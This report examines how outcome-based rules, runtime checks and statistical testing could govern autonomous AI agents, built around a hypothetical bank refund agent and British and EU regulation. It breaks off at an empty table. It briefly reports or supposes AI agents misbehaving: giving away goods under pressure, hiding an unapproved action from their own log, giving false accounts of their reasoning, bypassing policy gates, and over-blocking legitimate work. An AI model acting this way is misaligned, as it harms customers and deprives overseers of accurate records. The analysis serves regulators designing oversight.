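# When outcome-based rules work and fail for autonomous AI agent deployments

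## What outcome-based rules are and how they apply to AI agents

An outcome-based rule tells a company what result it must achieve or avoid and leaves the method to the company. To meet a limit on smokestack emissions, for example, a factory's owner may fit a filter, change the fuel or run the plant for fewer hours. The main alternative is to tell the company what to do, such as which filter to buy and how often to clean it. Regulators use outcome-based rules in environmental protection, transport safety and finance, often calling them performance-based regulation. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) traces the idea back at least to the Code of Hammurabi.

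Whether outcome-based rules can govern AI agents is now a practical question. In November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, set out what it expects of companies that build or use agents. The FCA observed that firms are moving from testing agents to deploying them (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*).

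### AI agents and the companies behind them

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, chooses its own steps and acts on outside systems through software tools, with limited human approval along the way. Researchers have no widely accepted definition (*Defining AI Agents*, 2026), and the European Union's AI Act does not define the term. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) instead describes agents by what they do. An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes something in the outside world (for example, by sending an email or moving money) and adjusts its plan based on the results. The paper identifies tool calling as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

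A bank might use an agent to handle 100,000 customer complaints a month. The agent reads each complaint, looks up the account, works out whether the bank made a mistake, writes the reply and, if it decides in the customer's favour, pays a refund. Staff see only the cases it passes to them. The bank sets the goal, and the agent chooses how to reach it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a split between goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, and solution autonomy, which goes to the agent.

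Several companies are usually involved in such a system. The developer trains the underlying model. The integrator builds the model into a product, in this case a complaints handler connected to the payment system. The deployer, here the bank, uses the agent and answers to the regulator for that activity. One company may fill two of these roles, and there may be several integrators. The names for these roles vary. Reed and colleagues call the integrator the "deployer" and the bank the "user", while the AI Act calls the company that supplies an AI system its "provider".

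Each party in this chain knows different things about the agent. Reed and colleagues write that developers know the limits and common failures of their models but not how customers will use those models. Integrators adapt the model for the setting where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. Deployers understand the use best but may not know about faults that the developer or integrator has already found. For example, a developer might know that its model gives in to persistent users but not that someone has connected it to a refund account.

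### Kinds of rule

A regulator could write very different rules for the complaints agent. The figures in these examples are invented.

| Kind of rule | What it fixes | A version for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | A specific action or technology | A member of staff must approve every refund above £100 before the agent pays it. |
| Process rule | Planning, risk assessment and internal controls | The bank must assess the risks of the agent's refund decisions before launch and every three months afterwards, record its controls and test them. |
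| Outcome-based rule | The result to achieve or avoid | At least 98% of customers with a valid claim must receive the correct refund within 14 days. |
| Principle | A broad duty, applied case by case | The bank must treat customers who complain fairly. |
| Property-based standard | Properties of the agent in use | Staff can halt the agent within one minute. It cannot pay more than £500 on any complaint, whatever its instructions. Every payment traces back to a complaint and to the manager who gave the agent its authority. |

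The bank could comply with the prescriptive rule from the first day and prove it from the payment log. But the approvals might still catch few errors, because people who review an AI system's suggestions all day can start approving them without checking, a danger that Reed and colleagues also raise. Under the process rule, which the academic literature calls management-based regulation, the bank must give the regulator an assessment and have working controls. If it did this conscientiously and still underpaid thousands of customers, it would have complied with the process rule but breached the outcome-based rule.

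Principles and outcome-based rules are easy to confuse, and the FCA describes its own approach as both "principles-based and focused on outcomes". They differ in what the regulated firm has to work out. A bank with a target of 98% within 14 days knows the required result and must find a way to achieve it. Under a duty of fairness, it must first decide what the duty requires, for example, whether an agent that pays articulate customers sooner than inarticulate ones has treated anybody unfairly.

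Loose wording makes the two more alike. Coglianese and colleagues, whose report summarises a workshop of American regulators and academics, give the example of a rule requiring a railway to keep trackside plants from becoming "a fire hazard" or blocking the view. Another rule could require the railway to keep plants at least three feet from the track. Both leave the method open, but an inspector needs to use judgment only to apply the first. The report also separates rules by how close they are to the final goal. "Prevent injuries from aircraft crashes" states the goal itself and leaves an airline nearly all the choices. Requiring aircraft to have enough engine power to reach cruising altitude quickly sets a narrower target that serves that goal, and leaves the airline far fewer choices.

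In practice, regulators mix these kinds of rules. American railway regulators set a crashworthiness standard for passenger cars, which is a performance requirement, but also prescribe a fixed protocol for inspecting trains. Other regulators prescribe a technology and add an equivalency clause, which lets a firm do something else if it can show that the result is as good. Outcome-based rules also become more prescriptive through guidance, because a regulator that publishes one soon has to explain what would satisfy it. Reed and colleagues argue that regulators then tend to be lenient with firms that followed the explanation. They conclude that an apparently absolute duty becomes, in practice, something like due diligence, which requires more than reasonable care but much less than a guarantee.

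### Property-based standards

A property-based standard names properties that a deployed agent must have without specifying how to build them. Useful properties for agents include being stoppable, staying within granted permissions, and leaving a record that traces every action to someone with the authority to order it. For example, *AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model for AI agents, requires that policies limiting what an agent may do be enforced by mechanisms such as gateways or platform controls that run with the agent. A limit that exists only in the prompt does not count, since the agent may ignore it. An integrator can meet this requirement in several ways. Other items in the model, such as written documentation of the agent's known limitations or a set of automated tests, belong with process rules because they describe what people have done around the agent, not how the agent is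 constrained.

Such a standard sits between means and outcome. Engine power, for example, depends on an aircraft's design and matters because it affects passengers' safety. An inspector can measure it before anyone boards. Similarly, before the refund agent launches and any customer can lose money, a tester can try to talk it into paying £501, press the stop control in the middle of a task, and trace a sample of fifty trial refunds back to their source.

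Passing the test does not show that customers get what the bank owes them. An agent could pass on all three counts and then turn down every third valid complaint. Each refusal would be within its permissions and fully recorded, and nobody would use the stop control because nobody had noticed anything wrong. Limiting losses to £500 per complaint would still allow £50 million of mistaken payments in a month with 100,000 complaints, so the bank would need a cap on the total as well. These properties limit the damage and make it easier to repair, but they have to be chosen with the outcome in mind, and somebody still has to check the outcome.

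### The case for outcome-based rules, and how agents strain it

The standard argument for outcome-based rules is that they let each firm look for the cheapest way to reach the required performance, and that they work better than rules tied to a particular technique when new technology and hazards appear. Under such a rule, the bank could reduce wrong refusals by changing the model, having a second agent check the first, or sending one class of complaint back to human staff. If a rule instead required human approval above £100, the bank would have to keep that safeguard even after a better one became available.

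This argument is stronger for AI than for railways because software changes faster. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes a related case for broad principles in regulating the most capable AI models. Specific rules give companies certainty and are easier to enforce, but they date quickly and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting with principles, overseeing compliance closely, and becoming more specific as knowledge grows. One of its stated assumptions is that companies can handle regulatory uncertainty, which is plausible for a leading AI developer or a large bank but much less so for a small lender buying an agent off the shelf. Coglianese and colleagues heard the same worry in 2002, when they were told that some small firms would rather have instructions than pay to work out their own method. Several participants in their workshop thought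 performance standards were preferable in the vast majority of situations, but the report concedes that there was little empirical evidence for this.

An outcome-based rule lets a firm choose its methods because the firm is supposed to know them better than the regulator does. This reasoning is weaker when the firm uses an AI agent, because the agent makes much of that choice and the firm cannot reliably predict its next step.

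*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes two trials in which Anthropic had an agent built on its Claude model run a small business. In the first, in 2025, the agent ran an office vending machine with instructions to make a profit. It found good products and adjusted its stock sensibly, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts to employees who asked, and finished the month at a loss. A later version, with better models and a second agent supervising, did much better in Anthropic's own offices but then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console. Models have since improved, and the sums were trivial. The difficulty for a regulator is that good results in one office were a poor guide to results in another, where people pushed the agent harder, as customers with a complaint have every reason to do.

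Banks have always been responsible for staff who choose their own methods, but Reed and colleagues argue that AI agents are harder to predict than staff. An agent may confuse correlation with cause, have a very different tolerance for risk from the bank's, or give a plausible but false account of its reasoning. The outcome-based rule is still meaningful, since the customer either received the right refund or did not. However, the bank is less able to ensure that result in advance, especially because knowledge is scattered along the supply chain. Dividing responsibility along that chain and measuring whether a refund was right are also difficult problems.

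Speed is another problem for outcome-based rules. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) described how the pace at which agents act and interact with one another magnifies risks to governance and financial stability. The refund agent closes roughly 140 complaints an hour, around the clock. If a faulty update goes in at 6 p.m. on Friday and staff find it at 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent will have handled nearly 9,000 complaints. A regulator that checks outcomes quarterly would find the breach long after the money had gone.

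### The rules that govern agents now

Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, takes an outcomes-based approach to AI. It plans no extra regulations for AI and relies on existing frameworks, chiefly the Consumer Duty and the regime that makes senior managers personally accountable. The Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, to give customers the information they need and to support them in pursuing their financial objectives. *The Mills Review*, the FCA's 2026 study of AI in retail finance, defends the outcomes-based approach and warns against rushing to write rules. But it also expects the Consumer Duty, the senior managers regime and other frameworks to come under increasing pressure as AI begins to act on behalf of firms and consumers, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026).

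The FCA's November 2026 statement added expectations but no rules. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) explains that a firm stays responsible for an agent whether it built or bought it. The firm should also be able to show that it understands how much autonomy the agent has, what risks follow, and what controls will manage them in real time and under stress. This second expectation is close to a process rule in substance. A month earlier, the regulator had published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). The British regime for agents already combines outcome-based rules with a growing body of supporting guidance.

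The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses outright, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, requires transparency from certain others and leaves the rest largely alone. General-purpose models, which most agents run on, have a separate chapter. The high-risk duties are mainly about process. Before selling a system, developers and integrators must complete risk management, testing and documentation. Deployers must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, look after the quality of input data, monitor the system, keep logs, and suspend use if risks emerge. Reed and colleagues observe that most of these are duties of care, because the deployer guarantees that monitoring exists but not that it will prevent all harm. They treat the duty to suspend as an exception because it is absolute.

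Few of these duties would apply to the refund agent. According to Nannini and colleagues, a customer-service agent that processes refunds is subject to the Act's transparency provisions and to data protection law, but is high-risk only if it forms part of credit or insurance decisions. The Act therefore does little to regulate whether an ordinary complaints agent issues correct refunds.

The Act's timetable has also slipped. According to *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), from the European Parliament's research service, the first bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the chapter on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Most of the remaining rules took effect on 2 August 2026, and some additional bans on 2 December 2026. An amendment passed in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028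 for AI inside regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies had missed two deadlines, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. Raposo, who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels mainly gave itself more time. A bank that moved its agent from refunds to credit decisions today would have about a year before the high-risk duties applied.

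## Turning a required outcome into something that can be tested

Two inspectors could apply the refund agent's 98% target to the same bank in the same month and disagree about whether the bank had complied. One might count only the complaints the agent accepted as valid, and find that nearly all of those customers got their money on time. The other might also reopen complaints the agent refused, and find hundreds of customers the bank should have paid. The bank and the regulator therefore need to agree on what to count, and how, before anyone looks at the results.

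### From goal to verdict

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) draws on ordinary auditing to define when an outsider can check a claim about an agent. The claim must name the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed to test it, who writes each record, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain those records. "Our agent is safe" can't be checked because it specifies none of these things. A percentage target also needs a definition of failure, a way of counting and a threshold. For the refund agent, the full set might look like this, again with invented figures.

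| Step | What the bank and the regulator fix in advance |
|---|---|
| Event | A failure is a valid claim on which the bank pays nothing, pays after 14 days, or pays an amount more than £1 away from what version 4 of its refund policy gives. |
| Scope | All complaints that reached the agent in March, including those it refused and those it passed to staff. |
| Measure | Reviewers draw complaints at random, judge each without seeing the agent's decision, and stop when they have 1,000 valid claims. They then count the failures. |
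| Threshold | A failure rate of 2%, judged at 95% confidence. |
| Records | The complaints inbox, the payment ledger and the agent's own log. Different systems write the first two, and the agent controls neither. |
| Decision rule | Up to 12 failures support the bank's claim to have met the target. 29 or more contradict it. Anything between leaves the question open. |

The scope includes complaints the agent refused, since otherwise the agent would decide which of its own mistakes count. It also includes complaints the agent passed to staff, since otherwise the agent could improve its score by handing over everything difficult. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in companies, calculates a 95% lower bound on success only for the cases the system handled alone. It assumes a success rate for human review and gives no confidence bound for it. The paper also sets its thresholds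 using one group of cases and freezes them before testing on 375 others, so nobody can adjust the rule to suit the results.

A result between 12 and 29 failures in 1,000 doesn't settle whether the bank complies. With 15 failures, for example, 98.5% of the sampled customers got the right refund, but a bank failing exactly 2% of its customers would still produce a sample at least that good about 15% of the time. A regulator can narrow this gap by paying for a larger sample. It can also put the burden of proof on the bank, so that an unsettled result counts as a failure to show compliance. The rule should state who bears the uncertainty.

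Missing records can also leave a claim unsettled. Zhao's main example is a firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. An auditor can check a more specific claim, that every external email with an attachment in March fell within a permission that named the recipient and the file and that a signed-in person had approved beforehand. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded a confirmation, but the separate server that issues permissions had none on file. If that server's records are complete, this one email is enough to make the claim false. For another email, the firm had lost the server's records for the relevant hour. The right verdict there is "undecidable", because the permission may have existed, and the auditor should name the record that would have settled it.

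Supporting such a claim is much harder than contradicting it, because one proven exception contradicts it, while support requires evidence that no email escaped the records. Zhao proves this by supposing that the agent could have sent an unapproved email and left it out of its log. The log would then look the same whether or not the claim was true, so no sound rule that relied on the log alone could return "supported". Digital signatures do not help, because they protect existing entries but cannot show that an entry is missing. Zhao constructed the example for teaching and has not tried the method on a real firm. The method also leaves out sampling, which a rule with a percentage target needs.

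### How many trials a threshold needs

If an agent fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that n clean trials cannot rule out at 95% confidence. This rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates that ten clean trials leave open a failure rate of up to 25.9%, though the actual rate may be lower.

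By this rule, about 150 clean trials would support a failure rate below 2%. Testing for rarer and more serious failures takes far more trials. Suppose the regulator also requires that the agent send money to the wrong person in no more than 1 in 100,000 complaints. Supporting that limit would take about 300,000 clean trials, equal to three months of the bank's complaints. If the agent misdirects one payment during the test, the required number of trials rises to about 474,000, and if it misdirects two, to about 630,000. *CORE-RL* (2026) shows the same growth for a looser target in a simulated control task. Supporting a 5% failure rate at 90% confidence took 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

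A test that demands no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent that misdirects 1 payment in 200,000 has half the error rate the rule allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 trials without a mistake. Somebody also has to work out the right answer for every trial. At ten minutes per case, 300,000 cases would take one reviewer 50,000 hours, or roughly 30 years of full-time work. Even if an agent meets the limit of 1 in 100,000 exactly, the bank should still expect about one misdirected payment a month.

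Testing alone is impractical for the most demanding targets. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that demonstrating a one-in-a-billion failure rate takes about three billion runs without a failure. The paper proposes proving by analysis that most of the program cannot fail, then testing only the rest. The bank could do something similar with a payment gateway that sends refunds only to the account already on file. Suppose this makes a misdirected payment impossible except when the customer has recently changed accounts, which happens in 1% of complaints. The bank can then tolerate a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 within that 1%, so it needs only 3,000 trials of such cases without a failure, a hundredth of the number it would need without the gateway.

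Published test results seldom allow this kind of calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined reports from AI developers that gave zero or near-zero rates of some event. One result came from repeated runs of a single task, and another counted tasks, with the model having 30 attempts at each. Neither count can serve as the number of independent trials in the formula, and a reported 0% with no denominator does not even establish that the event never happened.

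### Where the assumptions fail

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble live use, that the agent stays the same and that somebody recognises every failure. All of these assumptions are doubtful for AI agents, even if nobody tries to manipulate the test.

The trials are not independent, because one model handles every case. If the agent misunderstands joint accounts, it is likely to get many joint-account complaints wrong in the same way, and testing it on a thousand easy complaints would do little to expose the problem. Survey statisticians adjust for such clustering by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. Suppose the 300,000 trials consist of 300 kinds of complaint with 1,000 cases each, and ρ is 0.1. As a rough guide, they are equivalent to about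 3,000 independent trials, which support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100,000.

Test cases also differ from live ones. Last year's complaints contain none of the tricks customers will learn once they know they are dealing with an agent. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* argues that trials under human review also fall short, because they measure how often the agent fails while somebody is checking it, and the bank needs to know how often it will fail without review.

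Updates cause a different problem because, under the formula, a change to the model, its instructions or its tools produces a new agent. If the developer updates the model every two months, a bank that needs three months of clean complaint records never finishes the test. Results from the old version are still useful, but deciding how useful requires judging how similar the versions are.

Having a second AI model check the first would avoid 50,000 hours of human review, but it works poorly if the two models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had been guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A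 model acting as judge overrated models weaker than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of programming problems in which a majority vote of five models achieved less than half the improvement that independence would have allowed. The bank can still use an AI judge, but human reviewers must check a random sample of its verdicts, including passes, to estimate how many failures it misses.

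### Accuracy, robustness and consistency in the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lives. The supplier must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. The article names some things to measure but leaves others to define the event and the threshold.

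Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these measures suit systems with fixed tasks, such as recognising images, but fit agents badly. Measuring accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities, and no single allocation is clearly correct. Consistency has the same weaknesses as accuracy and robustness, because in practice it usually means that one of them varies little over time.

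They consider robustness the best of the three because it concerns stable behaviour as conditions change. But the Act treats it mainly as resistance to technical faults, with backups and fail-safe plans as the remedy. An agent may pursue its goal by means nobody intended, or a group of agents may cause harm together, without any technical fault. Pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, for example, learned to keep margins high at drivers' expense. Article 9 requires continuous risk management, which can catch some of these failures, but it covers only risks that the supplier can reasonably reduce through design or technical information.

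This criticism is strongest for tasks like housing allocation. Most refunds have a correct amount, so accuracy is a good enough measure for them. Consistency can also mean getting the same result each time a task is repeated, which is more useful to measure than steady accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) runs each task several times and scores its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. Two agents that both succeed 80% of the time can score very differently. An agent that always handles the same 80% of tasks correctly and always fails the rest scores 1, while an agent with an 80% chance of success on every task scores 0.36. The bank can learn which cases the first agent gets wrong and send them to staff, but it can't do that with the second. The bank still has to measure accuracy as well, because an agent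 that is always wrong also scores 1.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, though newer models may have narrowed the gap. More important for rule-writing, the paper leaves safety out of the overall average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% would still score well. A regulator that wanted a single score for the refund agent would have the same problem, so it should keep a separate limit for the failures it fears most.

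### The competent human as a benchmark

Where nobody can agree on a number, a regulator can require an agent to do as well as a competent person. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for self-driving cars. The government must write safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that their use improves road safety. The law already judges human drivers against the same benchmark.

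Regulators still have to turn the standard into a test. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, the Department for Transport considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain has too few self-driving vehicles to produce statistically significant results soon. A fair comparison is also hard to construct because risk varies between types of road and the collision records have gaps. Collision figures become available only after the vehicles are on the road, too late to inform the decision to authorise them. The department instead proposed ten principles that mostly describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, which examiners can assess in simulation, on test tracks and on roads. According to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026), the final statement should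 go to Parliament in 2027.

How hard a human benchmark is to meet depends on which human is chosen. The consultation cites research by Waymo, the American driverless taxi operator, that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. But the department reads this as a comparison with average drivers, who include the drunk and the distracted. A careful and competent driver is harder to beat. The United Nations rules for automated driving, adopted in June 2026, also use a competent human as the benchmark. They combine it with a structured safety argument and continuous monitoring of vehicles in use, according to UN News (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no single numerical pass mark.

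Reed and colleagues propose extending the benchmark to AI agents in other regulated activities. They argue that when a rule fixes an outcome, the test is the same for an agent as for a person. Duties such as reasonable care are harder to test, since courts apply them by imagining what a competent person would have done. The proposed standard for these duties is that an agent should perform at least as well as a human in the same situation. Professionals could then judge an agent's work as they judge each other's, and the public would get a standard it already accepts. Reed and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as a diagnostic system slightly worse than a specialist, which people might accept if specialists were scarce and the system greatly shortened the wait.

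For the refund agent, the bank would first need to know how often its staff make mistakes, which it may never have measured. Suppose it finds that they get 3% of claims wrong. To have a good chance of showing that an equally accurate agent is no more than one percentage point worse, the bank would need about 3,600 reviewed cases each from the staff and the agent, which it could afford. But many activities have no such measure, as Reed and colleagues concede, and assessment depends on peer review. Experts may disagree, and they may be poor at spotting mistakes that no person would make, especially when the agent explains them fluently.

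Even a reliable comparison of average error rates doesn't show how errors are distributed. Fifty complaint handlers misread the rules in different ways, so a customer who gets a wrong answer from one may get the right answer from another. An agent with the same average error rate may apply a single misreading to every customer in the same position. If several banks use the same model, changing banks may not help either. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 employers each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the employers' interview decisions had been independent. The human benchmark therefore needs to limit errors that fall repeatedly on the same people, as well as the average error rate.

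### Which properties can be tested

Some requirements avoid these difficulties because a machine can check them before the agent acts. According to Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, a requirement suits an automatic check if the relevant facts are available before the action, the rule is definite, and checking afterwards would be too late. Requirements that call for social or ethical judgment are poorly suited. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, a list of approved vendors and a rule that a person must approve purchases above €5,000 both score high on suitability. A requirement that the ranking of suppliers be fair, explainable and open to challenge scores low, and Koch leaves it to design, audits and human review.

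Applied to the refund agent, the same reasoning gives an order from easiest to hardest.

| Property | How to test it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pays no more than £500 on a complaint | Attempt larger payments through every route to the payment system, including several small ones | Whether the bank owed the money |
| Stops within one minute | Press the stop control at random moments and look for payments that still go out | Whether anyone will notice a problem in time to press it |
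| Pays the correct amount | Compare a random sample with the decisions of independent reviewers | Very rare failures, and cases on which reviewers disagree |
| Resists persuasion | Have testers argue for refunds that the bank does not owe | Tactics that no tester tried |
| Treats customers fairly | Submit the same claim in fluent and in broken English and compare the results | Differences that nobody thought to test, and whether equal treatment is what fairness requires |
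| Is loyal to the customer | Check whether it mentions a larger refund that the customer has not asked for | How far it should put the customer's interests above the bank's |

The tests for fairness and loyalty are worth running because an agent that fails one has breached its duty. But passing doesn't prove compliance, since each test covers only one narrow example of a broad duty. Koch recommends asking whether a control keeps the meaning of the original objective or has reduced it to a misleading rule of thumb. If the regulator announced that fairness required only passing the language test, the bank could pass it and still treat elderly customers badly.

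### From written policy to runtime checks

A runtime check is software that inspects each action an agent proposes and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. Koch turns a written requirement into a runtime check by specifying who is acting, the type of action, what it affects, the condition, the decision, the evidence to keep and the person accountable. For example, under the rule "Refunds above £500 need approval", the check holds a payment the agent requests to a customer's account if the total for that complaint exceeds £500, unless a manager has approved that amount for that customer. The check records the decision, and the head of complaints is responsible for the rule.

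Writing hundreds of such rules by hand is slow. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) automates the work for simulated airline and retail customer-service agents. It splits a written policy into clauses, and a language model proposes rules for each one. Ordinary software then checks whether each rule can work with the agent's tools. The rules that pass control a gate that relies only on tool results and what the user has said, so an agent cannot get past it by claiming that the customer agreed.

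The software had to repair or reject 37% of the proposed rules for the airline and 13% of those for the retailer. The retail policy told the agent to authenticate the user first, and the language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that look up a user's identity, so no customer could have been authenticated. In a trial with a telephone company's policy, an instruction to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. That rule was technically sound, so it passed the first check. Yu and colleagues caught it by replaying old conversations, in which it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests made during successfully completed tasks.

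With the corrected rules in place, the share of consequential actions that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. The airline agent also took far fewer consequential actions overall, 116 instead of 353, although it completed tasks more consistently. Blocking can also interfere with legitimate work. In a workplace messaging test, one repair to the rules cut successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) used the same family of customer-service tests but found no significant effect from the gates it tried.

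A gate enforces the rule as written, which may differ from the one the regulator meant. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a language model translating a policy may drop a clause, add one or misstate a condition, and that the gate cannot recover what the translation lost. The paper recommends checking that every requirement in the original has at least one matching rule. For the refund agent, a person who knows the refund policy should also work through real complaints, including ones the bank should pay, and compare the gate's decisions with what the policy is meant to do.

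## How broad principles were interpreted and enforced in British finance

British financial regulators have imposed broad duties, such as treating customers fairly, since the early 1990s, and firms have often disputed what these duties require. Software can't decide whether a bank has treated a customer fairly in the way it can block a refund above £500. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) was among the regulators most committed to broad duties. It regulated British finance from 2001 until 2013, when the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England took over its work.

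### The Principles and the rules beneath them

The FSA's rulebook contained eleven Principles for Businesses. Principle 6 required a firm to pay due regard to the interests of its customers and treat them fairly. Others required integrity, due skill and care, and adequate control of risk. *Making a success of Principles-based regulation* (Black, Hopper and Band, 2007) found three approaches under the FSA's label "principles-based regulation": broad standards in place of detailed rules, attention to results instead of procedures, and heavier reliance on senior managers.

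Several thousand pages of rules and guidance accompanied the Principles, many of them required by EU law. Firms also learned what the FSA expected through supervisors' visits, speeches, published examples of good and poor practice, and guidance written by trade associations. The FSA could "confirm" a trade association's guidance. A firm that followed confirmed guidance could cite it in its defence, but the FSA would not use departure from it as evidence of a breach.

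Black and colleagues use share dealing to explain why a regulator might want both principles and rules. A rule could require brokers to execute every order for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day. This is easy to apply, but a broker could avoid it by combining small orders into larger ones, and some customers would get a better price if the broker took longer. A longer rule with definitions and exceptions would fit its purpose better but be harder to apply, and it would still leave gaps. A duty to treat customers fairly covers all these cases and is hard to evade on a technicality. Its certainty depends on whether the firm, the regulator and any tribunal agree about what it means. Detailed rules also depend on shared understanding, because people can disagree about each added condition.

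A trading scheme at Citigroup showed that regulators can use broad principles to punish conduct that no specific rule prohibits. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) describes how five of the bank's London traders used a program that sent sell orders to several European government bond markets at once. They sold €12.9 billion of bonds within seconds and then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. No rule prohibited this, because nobody had imagined it. The FSA fined Citigroup £4 million and made it give up £9.96 million in profits for breaching its Principles on due care and risk control. The FSA had to show that the bank was at fault, but it didn't need to have foreseen the method. An AI agent that reached its goal by a method nobody had thought to forbid would present a regulator with the same problem.

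### Interpretive risk and the effect of punishment

Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, distinguishes formal principles-based regulation, which exists in the rulebook, from the substantive kind, in which officials and firms discuss what a rule is for, firms work out how to apply it, and supervisors look at results and internal controls and adjust enforcement to how a firm behaves. A regulator can have one without the other. British Columbia passed a principles-based securities law that never came into force, but the regulator still changed its supervision and enforcement. Conversely, the British and American accounting requirements relevant to the collapse of Enron were almost identical, although British regulators described theirs as principles-based.

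A firm subject to a principle faces what Black calls interpretive risk, the risk that a regulator or tribunal will later disagree with its reading. Regulators can make such disagreements less likely by publishing guidance, and can reduce the consequences for the firm through the way they enforce the principle.

Black argues that principles don't survive a regime that punishes every minor breach, because firms demand detailed rules for their own protection and the regulator ends up writing them. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a new way of handling complaints would save a bank £500,000, but the bank thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the regulator will call it unfair. If every breach brings a £5 million fine, the expected fine is £1 million, so the bank will keep its old method or ask for a rule stating exactly what it may do. If the regulator instead tells a bank that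 acted in good faith to change course and compensate customers, at a cost of £1 million, the expected cost falls to £200,000 and the new method is worth trying.

Too little enforcement is also a danger, since firms may stop taking the principles seriously. Black favours a "responsive" approach, in which the regulator negotiates first and imposes heavier sanctions if the firm doesn't improve. This works best with firms that understand their duties and mean to fulfil them. For firms that do neither, Black cites the legal scholar Robert Baldwin's view that precise rules work better, because a supervisor can point to the rule. The FSA became more willing to punish breaches of principle. Its first leaders had assured firms that it would not take action on a Principle alone, but cases based only on Principles rose from 30% of its enforcement actions in 2006/07 to 44% a year later.

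This tension over enforcement is one of seven paradoxes in Black's 2008 paper. Another is that general words acquire precise meanings in practice. The rules of London's junior stock market, AIM, set no minimum for the amount of a company's share capital available to the public, but the exchange expected at least 10%. Plain wording helped managers understand their duties, but the FSA explained fairness in so many speeches and papers that compliance staff worried about missing something.

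Freedom to choose a method could also produce uniformity, because firms bought similar systems from a small group of consultants. Black thought this a reasonable inference, though nobody had yet studied in detail how firms put the fairness duty into practice. Principles gave compliance departments a larger role, which weak departments struggled to fill. They encouraged firms to think ethically, but also to treat a possible breach as a risk to weigh against its cost. Principles could build trust between firms and the regulator, but only if some trust already existed.

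### Treating Customers Fairly

The FSA's main attempt to make a single Principle work was a programme called Treating Customers Fairly. It set six outcomes for customers, including suitable advice, clear information, and no unreasonable barriers to making a claim or complaint. Firms had to show fair treatment at every stage from product design to after-sales service. The FSA wrote no new rules to achieve this, but it set three deadlines.

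| Deadline | What firms had to show | Result |
|---|---|---|
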